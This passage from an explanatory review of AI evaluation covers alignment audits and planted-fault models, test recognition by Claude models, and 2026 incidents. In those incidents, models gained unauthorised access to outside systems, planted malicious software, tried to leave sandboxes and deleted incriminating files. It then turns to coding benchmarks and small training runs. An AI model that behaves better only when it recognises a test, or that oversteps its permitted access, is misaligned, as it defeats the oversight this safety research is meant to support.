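Gains on one kind of planted-fault model also failed to carry over to others. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest kind and 22.2% with the hardest. Tools that read or alter activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest kind, but lowered it by at least about 3.5 points on models with the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest kind, no tool added more than 2.1 points, so a team that had built only the easiest models would have recommended tools that fail on the others.

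Planting a fault can also leave clues that a natural fault would not. One of the models praised everything Anthropic's researchers did but treated other people normally. When user sampling made it write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, as in its training data. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that narrow training leaves readable traces in a model's activations. It also cites a finding that results from planted-fault models depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained them. An audit's success on such models is therefore weak evidence that it would find faults that arise during ordinary training.

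### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

A model can pass an audit because it recognises the audit. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 honeypot scenarios, which give a model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but in more than 80% of cases it remarked that the scenario looked like a test.

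To test whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, researchers suppressed it inside the model. They collected 14 directions in the activations that seemed related to it. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder and had labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the activations for two opposite prompts, such as one saying that the model is being tested and one saying that it is having a conversation. The researchers then steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every word it processed.

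| | Voiced recognition of a test | Misbehaved | Misbehaved with recognition suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The most effective direction restored about three quarters of the difference between the two models on the honeypots. Taken at face value, this result means that test recognition could explain much of the apparent improvement. On research sabotage, the same direction restored only a few points out of more than 40. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also improved in other ways. This dependence doesn't imply deceit, because recognising a test might simply remind the model of its principles.

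The 8–9% figure is the highest result from many directions, most of which gave between 0% and 5%, so luck probably contributed. Researchers had also adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without garbling the answers.

Steering itself may have changed the behaviour. Ten random directions of the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so a disturbance of that size is not enough on its own to cause it. But a direction related to tests might also carry something about ethics, or suppressing it might impair reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the deliberation that usually precedes such an act. Suppression may also have left the model with some recognition that it was being tested, in which case the true effect could be larger. The experiment shows that 0% was not a safe estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave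 outside a test, but it doesn't establish the actual rate.

Test recognition has since become more common. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic also reported that this recognition had so far had modest effects on the model's behaviour.

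### Training on scenarios like the tests

Sonnet 4.5 had another advantage on honeypots. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had trained it on artificial scenarios that resembled honeypots. Haiku 4.5 is the only other released model that had this training.

Kutasov and colleagues repeated the approach on Claude Sonnet 4 to see how well it generalised. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model declining to misbehave lowered the average misbehaviour rate on three honeypot tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out measures from automated audits, so it made the honeypots less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

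A very different dataset did better. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, but the model faces no temptation itself and takes no actions. Training on this dataset matched the roughly 1% rate with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also had the best overall score for misbehaviour in an older version of the automated audit. The honeypots still worked as a held-out test because the training data looked nothing like them.

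Evidence from released models supports the same conclusion. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail when tested for it, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models in situations unlike those in its training. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence because Sonnet 4.5 differed from those other models in many other ways.

### Measuring how closely an audit resembles real use

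If models behave differently in tests, auditors can try to make the tests harder to recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, proposed a measure called the realism win rate. A judge model compares an audit transcript with one from real use and picks which is the audit. The win rate is the share of pairs it gets wrong, so an audit it could not distinguish from real use would score about 50%.

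In five programming scenarios that tempt a model to cheat, Petri's ordinary audits had a win rate for realism of 4.6%. Kissane and colleagues then gave the auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions a developer writes for a model), tool descriptions and code to build its scenarios from. The win rate rose to 32.8%, but Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating did not change significantly. Perhaps realism makes little difference to this kind of cheating, or a model changes its behaviour only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it.

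High-stakes scenarios were harder to disguise, partly because unusual situations look like tests even when they are real. In one where a model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. The judge tended to misclassify real harmful conversations as tests when comparing them with ordinary ones. Auditors therefore have the most trouble making audits realistic in the high-stakes situations that worry them most.

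The win rate is itself a proxy. Two other measures of realism also improved with the real materials, which is good evidence for a difference that large. But each comparison set contained only 25 to 30 real transcripts from a narrow range of uses, and no one has yet shown that a higher win rate makes an audit better at predicting behaviour.

### Why pre-release audits gave no warning in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Anthropic blames recklessness in pursuit of a task and biased reasoning about evidence that the environment is real. Pre-release audits had found milder forms of both faults but had not revealed that such severe misbehaviour was possible.

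Before the incidents became public, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement with the report was over how much the alignment assessment could detect. An early version of Opus 4.6 was later found to have been involved in one of the incidents.

Anthropic's audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic has since added three kinds of scenario to its standard tests: an exercise whose only solution is out of bounds, tasks that require breaking out of a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and a simplified version of an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It is also extending its audits to runs with thousands of steps and to groups of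 agents.

Covering more conditions takes more compute. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the four steps of the Hugging Face attack with a simple automated audit. Although the auditor had a description of the behaviour to look for at each step, some steps took far more trials than others. A behaviour that appears in one run in a thousand has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs, and about a 50% chance in 700.

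### What the replications can predict

Anthropic ran its new scenarios on eight released models. The table gives the share of runs in which each model did something severely harmful in the cybersecurity exercise, such as planting malicious software, and the share in which it tried to leave the sandbox.

| | Severe harm in the exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
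| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was responsible for the incident that worries Anthropic most, and it stands out in the first column, which is some evidence in favour of the test. But the rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero. The scenarios measure different behaviours, so they need not agree, but neither ranks the models by overall safety. In the Hugging Face scenario, all eight models scored zero, while a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs. The scenario can therefore detect a willingness to attack, at least when it is strong.

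Opus 4.7 is harder to square with the new exercise because it attacked a real company in four separate runs, yet has one of the lowest scores in the first column. This is possibly because the new exercise states what is out of bounds, while the original instructions did not. When Anthropic replayed part of the original incident, Opus 4.7 acted against the company in about 69% of runs. Adding a notice that access was forbidden cut this to about 23%, and a more forceful instruction cut it to zero. A replication can therefore leave out the condition that led a model to misbehave.

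Anthropic also cautions that the automated auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably inflates the rates, and that nobody knows how often such conditions arise in real use. It adds that in every run with severe harm, the model had also written that its surroundings, or the people in them, were fake. The runs were simulations, so the model was correct, and it might behave better with real people.

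A model that believes it is being tested might also behave no better. During the real incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. Making that evidence clearer did little to stop these claims until the evidence was unambiguous. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have behaved better when it recognised a test, but concluding that a situation is simulated appears to make the later models more willing to do harm. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look either better or worse in an audit than it really is.

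XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 did better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests.

Audits had also failed to settle a choice between two versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained only one of them on exercises that reward a model for stopping when a task is impossible. The version without these exercises scored slightly worse in the audits, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

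Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. It later trained another version on a broader set of them and tested it for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). That version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Because the later version was trained on more of these exercises than the one Anthropic rejected, the comparison doesn't show how much safer the rejected version would have been.

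## Coding benchmarks: passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers

Coding benchmarks usually run automated tests on a model's code. Researchers can compare this popular proxy with something close to its target, because programmers can read the code and judge it themselves. An open-source project needs more than code that passes tests, and the maintainers who run it decide whether a proposed change is good enough to merge (add to the project). METR asked maintainers to judge patches that had passed the tests, and the maintainers rejected many.

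### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, such as a bug report, that a programmer has already resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to that code. It solves the task only if the patch passes every test in two sets, which the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. The second set passes both before and after the human fix, so it catches patches that break something else.

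In this design, the old code is a negative control, which always fails, and the fix that maintainers merged is a positive control, which passes.

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because some tests demanded details that the issue never mentioned and others could fail depending on the machine's Python version. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 tasks, with three working independently on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers of leading models soon began routinely reporting their scores on it. The screening improved the benchmark's construct validity as a test of bug fixing, but the engineers did not judge whether a maintainer would want the patches that passed.

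### Maintainers' reviews of passing patches

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small first comparison between passing tests and being ready to merge. METR gave an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken people an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff read 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a passing patch. Only four passing patches were reviewed, and the reviewers did not work on the projects.

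In the larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers reviewed test-passing patches by five models for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers came from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed the patches as they would ordinary contributions. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and did not reveal who or what had written each patch. It also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

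The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, though all had once been good enough to merge. They rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so much of the disagreement seems to be about finishing touches. METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

The models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks. Maintainers accepted their patches on about 21%, or a little over 30% after adjusting for how strict the maintainers were with human work. METR puts the adjusted gap at 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. About half of the passing patches would therefore have been rejected even after the adjustment.

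Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to detect. Others broke unrelated code or did not resolve the issue, so the tests were incomplete even as a check on correctness. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more acceptable patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without fixing the problem. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Claude models.

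METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt each, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the patch, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The comparison with human patches is also imperfect, because maintainers may have recognised code that was already in their project.

### Tests that reject correct patches

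Tests can also fail a correct patch, which makes a model look worse than it is. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One of these tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the task description left out. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a patch that fixed three.

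The 59.4% applies to tasks chosen because a strong model struggled with them. The 82 flawed tasks found there make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and the total share is higher if any of the other 362 tasks are flawed. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that 5–10% of tasks were flawed. METR's maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a test that would reject some correct patches can still be right to fail a particular patch. METR's 31 patches were also not a random sample.

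Such faults matter more as models improve. If no model could solve the 82 faulty tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit, so there was little room left for a better model to score higher.

### Tasks that models had seen in training

A model can exceed that limit if it has seen the answers. The issues, fixes and release notes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one, from the Django project, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included a remark that this parameter might have been added around Django 4.1.

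OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each, to test what they had memorized. GPT-5 had the answers, so another model checked that its prompts did not reveal them. In some cases, all three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the task, and Google's model could do so from the task's identifier alone.

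Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. This makes a gain of that size impossible to interpret, though it doesn't prove that memorization caused the gain. OpenAI showed that memorization affected individual cases but did not estimate how much it raised any model's total score. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026, saying that it increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

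METR's reviews could not have detected memorization. A model that has memorized the merged fix will write a patch that passes the tests and that the maintainer accepts, so memorization inflates both the test pass rate and the acceptance rate. Even the acceptance rates in METR's study may therefore overstate how often maintainers would accept a model's patches for issues it has never seen.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review with human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. A model that solved every task except the 200 from the automated review would score 72.6%,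 so at least 7.7 points of the best score came from tasks OpenAI regards as broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix can pass.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail, including checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would help most with broken tasks, because it would show whether one model still leads another when those tasks are removed.

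### Overstated level and lost trend

A benchmark that exaggerates how good models are can still show whether they are improving, as long as it exaggerates by a constant amount. METR similarly suggested in 2025 that the trend in capabilities may be more useful than any single measurement, and that models might be improving at documentation and style about as quickly as at passing tests, but from a lower starting point.

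The 2026 data allow a rough check. The table lists the five models in order of release, from June 2024 to September 2025. A model's time horizon, as estimated by METR, is how long a person would need for a task at which the model succeeds half the time.

| | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
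| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

On a linear fit, pass rates rose by about 28 percentage points a year. METR found that adjusted maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, so it gained roughly 18 points a year, about two thirds as much as the pass rates.

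Acceptance can rise by fewer percentage points than the pass rate without the tests becoming a worse predictor of acceptance. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the patches that pass. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 60%, acceptance rises from 20% to 30%. The gap widens from 20 points to 30, but the pass rate still predicts the acceptance rate exactly. In METR's data, maintainers accepted about 57% of passing patches after the adjustment. If that share had stayed constant, acceptance would have risen by 16 points a year, close to the actual 18.

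The evidence that the gap is widening is also much weaker than the evidence that it exists. The gap appeared in all three projects, but in scikit-learn acceptance rose faster than the test scores. Overall, the difference in growth had a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark at its release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

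Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* interprets the same acceptance rates far more pessimistically, concluding that models had not become better programmers for over a year. It compares three ways of predicting each model's rate from the others. A flat line had a mean squared error of 0.0100, a single step upwards 0.0117 and METR's gentle slope 0.0129. But those errors correspond to typical misses of about 10, 11 and 11 percentage points, and with five models a flat line can have the lowest error simply because there is too little data to estimate a slope. The comparison is a good reason to doubt any precise figure for growth in acceptance, but it is weak evidence that growth was zero.

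The table gives clearer reason to doubt comparisons between similar models. GPT-5 had 61 patches that passed the tests, against 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But its time horizon based on maintainers' decisions was a quarter as long as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and no better than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a year earlier. METR warns that these horizons involve extrapolation, since few of the tasks are very short or very long, but its finding about GPT-5's code quality is consistent with the gap. The test scores would have given a team almost no basis for choosing between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a team that changed its training to gain two more passing patches could not have known whether maintainers would like the result.

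The share of passing patches that maintainers accept could also change if developers optimise for the tests. METR raised this concern in 2025 because developers increasingly train models with rewards that a program can calculate. Those rewards tend to leave out documentation and how well the code fits with the rest of a project.

### FrontierCode 2.0

One response is to make the proxy resemble the maintainer's decision. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, launched FrontierCode in June 2026 to measure whether maintainers would merge a model's patch. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, so a model has to work out from the project what its maintainers would want.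 Cognition does not plan to publish the tasks, which should limit leaks into training data.

For each task, the maintainer writes a list of criteria and decides which are blockers, meaning faults that would stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted sum of the criteria it meets. Several kinds of check feed into this:

- Ordinary tests check the patch's behaviour. For open-ended tasks, a language model may first adapt the tests or the code, so that a correct patch does not fail over a function's name.
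- The model's own tests must fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the original problem.
- Limits on the size and location of the changes catch patches that alter more than they need to.
- A language model grades style and design against written instructions.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) keeps most of this method but uses larger changes and 55% more projects. It also adds criteria for thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the description mentions only one place. The table compares eight models' scores on this version and the previous one.

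| | Version 1.1 | Points lost | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 22.7 | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 26.1 | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 24.6 | 19.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a higher score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

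The same eight models averaged 48.5% on the old version and 28.6% on the new one. Part of the drop may come from the scoring rule, since tasks in the new version have 43% more blockers. If a patch had an independent 95% chance of meeting each blocker, it would pass a task with ten blockers 60% of the time and a task with 14 blockers 49% of the time. The scores therefore depend heavily on how many requirements the benchmark lists. The order of the models changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between versions, though this drops to 0.60 without the top two models. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth.

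FrontierCode's judgement of what a project would merge is also a proxy, and Lu and colleagues describe several checks on it. Each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately bad patch, then tests whether a valid but unusual patch fails. The author also writes four patches of different quality, which should receive clearly different scores. Cognition's researchers review every task and solve a random subset themselves. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but they describe it in two ways. In one place it means fewer wrong patches accepted than on SWE-bench Pro. In another it means fewer errors of both kinds, accepting wrong patches and rejecting valid ones, than on leading benchmarks in general.

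The four graded patches go further than the usual pass-or-fail controls by testing whether scores rank patches correctly. But the same person wrote both the criteria and the patches. For SWE-bench Verified, METR showed models' patches to maintainers who had no part in the task and compared their decisions with the scores. Lu and colleagues do not report a similar check.

Such a comparison might well reveal disagreements. METR's maintainers turned down 32% of the human patches their own projects had merged, so one maintainer's list of blockers may not match a colleague's decision. In one FrontierCode task, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed because it sent the first line of a long warning through a new function and the remaining lines through the old one. The program prints the same text either way, but the maintainer made this a blocker because a later change to the function could separate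 the lines. That concern is reasonable, but another maintainer might have merged the patch or asked for a quick correction. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found flaws in the original. FrontierCode may therefore set a higher standard for models than the projects set for human contributors.

Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* reports an outside run of 132 FrontierCode tasks. It averages three attempts at each task to reduce the effect of luck, and scores an attempt zero if Cognition's own tools detect that the agent looked up the solution. But it applies the same criteria as the original benchmark, so it can't show whether maintainers would agree with those criteria.

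## Small training runs as a guide to large ones

Before training a model, a developer has to choose the training data, the architecture (the layout of the network) and the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters after each batch of text). Trying every option on a full-size model would cost far too much, so laboratories try them on small ones. The cost of a run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text. Developers usually increase both together, so a model ten times as large costs about a hundred times as much to train. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run with 1 billion parameters costs as much as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 with 4 million.

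The usual score for a small run is its average loss per token on held-out text. The loss at each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Using this score to guide a large run relies on two proxies, because the small model stands in for the large one and the loss stands in for what the model can do.

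### Rank reversals

A small run doesn't have to predict the large model's loss. It only has to put the options in the same order. A rank reversal occurs when the option that is better at a small size is worse at a large one. Suppose two datasets, A and B, give these losses, where n is the model's size in units of 100 million parameters:

- A: loss = 2.4 + 0.9n^(−0.3)
- B: loss = 2.0 + 1.4n^(−0.3)

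| Parameters | Loss with A | Loss with B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.20 | 4.79 | A |
| 100 million | 3.30 | 3.40 | A |
| 1 billion | 2.85 | 2.70 | B |
| 10 billion | 2.63 | 2.35 | B |

The curves cross at about 210 million parameters. A team that tested only at 100 million would choose A, even if it repeated the runs to measure A's lead more precisely. If the team also tested at 10 million, it would see A's lead shrink from 0.59 at 10 million to 0.10 at 100 million.

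Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found that the ranking of two repetition counts reversed as models grew. They mixed 100 million tokens of specialised text with general web text in a fixed ratio and varied the number of passes through the specialised part. With mathematical and scientific text, 16 passes beat 8 in a model with 50 million parameters, but 8 beat 16 by 0.10 nats at 80 million. At 520 million, 8 passes won by 0.52 nats in one set of six paired runs and 0.51 in another, and did better in all twelve pairs. A team that chose 16 passes based on the smallest model would have done twice as much training for a worse result.

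Wang and Kanamori describe the reversal with two opposing effects. Longer training lowers the loss, while repetition raises the loss on new text. In their fits, the effect of repetition grows faster with model size, presumably because larger models memorise repeated text more easily.

### Optimisers

AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for language models, and researchers have proposed many replacements that they say train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They suspected that earlier comparisons had used a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe for a model with about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most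 of those claimed for its rivals.

To tune every optimiser equally, the team changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until nothing helped. This took too much compute for the largest models, so they fitted formulas to the best settings at smaller sizes and used them to choose settings at 1.2 billion parameters. They measured speedup as the amount of text AdamW would need to reach another optimiser's loss, divided by the amount that optimiser had used.

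No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest, including Muon and Soap, adjust each matrix of parameters as a whole, whereas AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. Their advantage fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the models trained longest with Muon and AdamW had almost the same average score on ten benchmarks (67.0% for Muon and 67.2% for AdamW). A formula fitted to 16 runs predicts that the ranking would reverse at 7 billion parameters, with Muon doing slightly worse than AdamW, but the team did not train a model of that size to check.

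The ranking of optimisers also depended on the amount of training text. Muon did best with 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron, another matrix-based optimiser, overtook it at 160. Two runs' loss curves could also cross as the learning rate fell towards the end of training, so comparing half-finished runs can favour the wrong optimiser.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that the advantage shrinks as models grow. They found that Muon, Soap and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as long as the learning rate and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) were adjusted correctly for model size. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW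 at 1.4 billion parameters.

Small errors in the settings matter this much because loss falls very slowly as computation increases. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in computation. A slightly wrong learning rate on the large model can therefore hide the whole advantage of a better optimiser.

Qiu and colleagues have the stronger evidence on this point. They halved and doubled the learning rate and weight decay on their larger models for all four optimisers, and no change improved the result. Wen, Hall and colleagues confirmed their formulas with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW. The studies also used different batch sizes. Qiu and colleagues' main comparison used only 20 tokens per parameter, so the advantage could be smaller with more text.

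*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the very large models trained with Muon. This shows that Muon works at that scale, but training a model once with Muon does not show how well AdamW would have done. The small runs seem to have identified a good optimiser, though many of them overestimated its advantage over AdamW.

Which optimizer wins can also depend on whether runs are compared by data or by training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons that used equal amounts of data. But AdamW led on the language tasks when runs were compared by training time, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of its training time. The models were small and ran on a single chip. Wen, Hall and colleagues cite earlier work in which a better implementation cut the extra time to under 10%.

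### Choosing training data

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public test of using small training runs to choose data. The team trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. They ranked the datasets by the average accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They then counted how often results from smaller models correctly identified the better of two datasets.

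Ranking datasets by the results of 150-million-parameter models put about 80% of pairs in the right order. With 25 datasets there are 300 pairs, so about 60 were in the wrong order. Some of those errors are noise rather than true reversals, since rerunning a 1-billion-parameter model with a new seed could move its accuracy by about 2 percentage points on most tasks. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from a curve fitted to several model sizes. For the same compute, none identified the better dataset more reliably than ranking the datasets at one size.

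The benchmark mattered more. Very small models could predict how the datasets would rank on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, even nearly full-size runs did little better than guessing. Predictions were best when the datasets' scores were far apart compared with the variation between random seeds, as range restriction implies.

A small model that gets every programming problem wrong has zero accuracy whatever its training data, but it may still give the correct program a higher probability after training on one dataset than on another. Ranking datasets by this probability instead of accuracy raised the share of correct decisions on two programming benchmarks from near chance to about 80%, but did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

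Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that such tests train every dataset with the same settings. Developers tune the settings for the dataset they finally choose, so the tests should compare each dataset at its own best settings. The paper compared DCLM, a collection of web text, with a version that had more of its repeated text removed. A 125-million-parameter model did better on the original at one common learning rate, but at a slightly higher rate it did better on the other version, in both loss and benchmark accuracy.

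They explain the flip by considering a single training step with learning rate η. The validation loss changes by approximately

−η g_val·g + (η²/2) gᵀHg

where g is the gradient on the training data (the direction that most increases the loss there), g_val is the gradient on the validation data, and H describes how the validation loss curves. The first term measures how well the training data point the model towards the validation data. The second grows with the square of the learning rate and can outweigh the first. Suppose a step on dataset A lowers the loss by 2η − 5η² and a step on B lowers it by 1.8η − 2η². At a rate of 0.01, A is better (0.0195 against 0.0178), but at 0.1, B is better (0.16 against 0.15).

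Wang, Wu and colleagues propose training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. This makes the models worse but the ranking of datasets more accurate. The single-step argument does not explain why, because in the example a tiny rate favours A, although B is better when each dataset gets its best rate (0.405 against 0.2). They do prove, for a much simpler kind of model, that a small enough learning rate probably puts datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide model would.

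The main support comes from their experiments, with more than 20,000 training runs. They trained three kinds of small model, with 70 to 125 million parameters, on 23 datasets and compared the resulting dataset rankings with those from a larger model tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation was below 0.75 when the small models used the usual learning rates and above 0.92 when they used low ones. If scores are roughly normal, the small models put at most about 78% of dataset pairs in the right order at the usual rates and at least about 88% at low ones. Among the top few datasets in the usual ranking, even the best could give a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best dataset overall.

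These experiments used models of at most 1 billion parameters and never repeated any text, so they provide no evidence about reversals like the one Wang and Kanamori found. A very low learning rate might well hide the harm from repetition, because the small model would memorise less.

### Loss as a proxy for task performance

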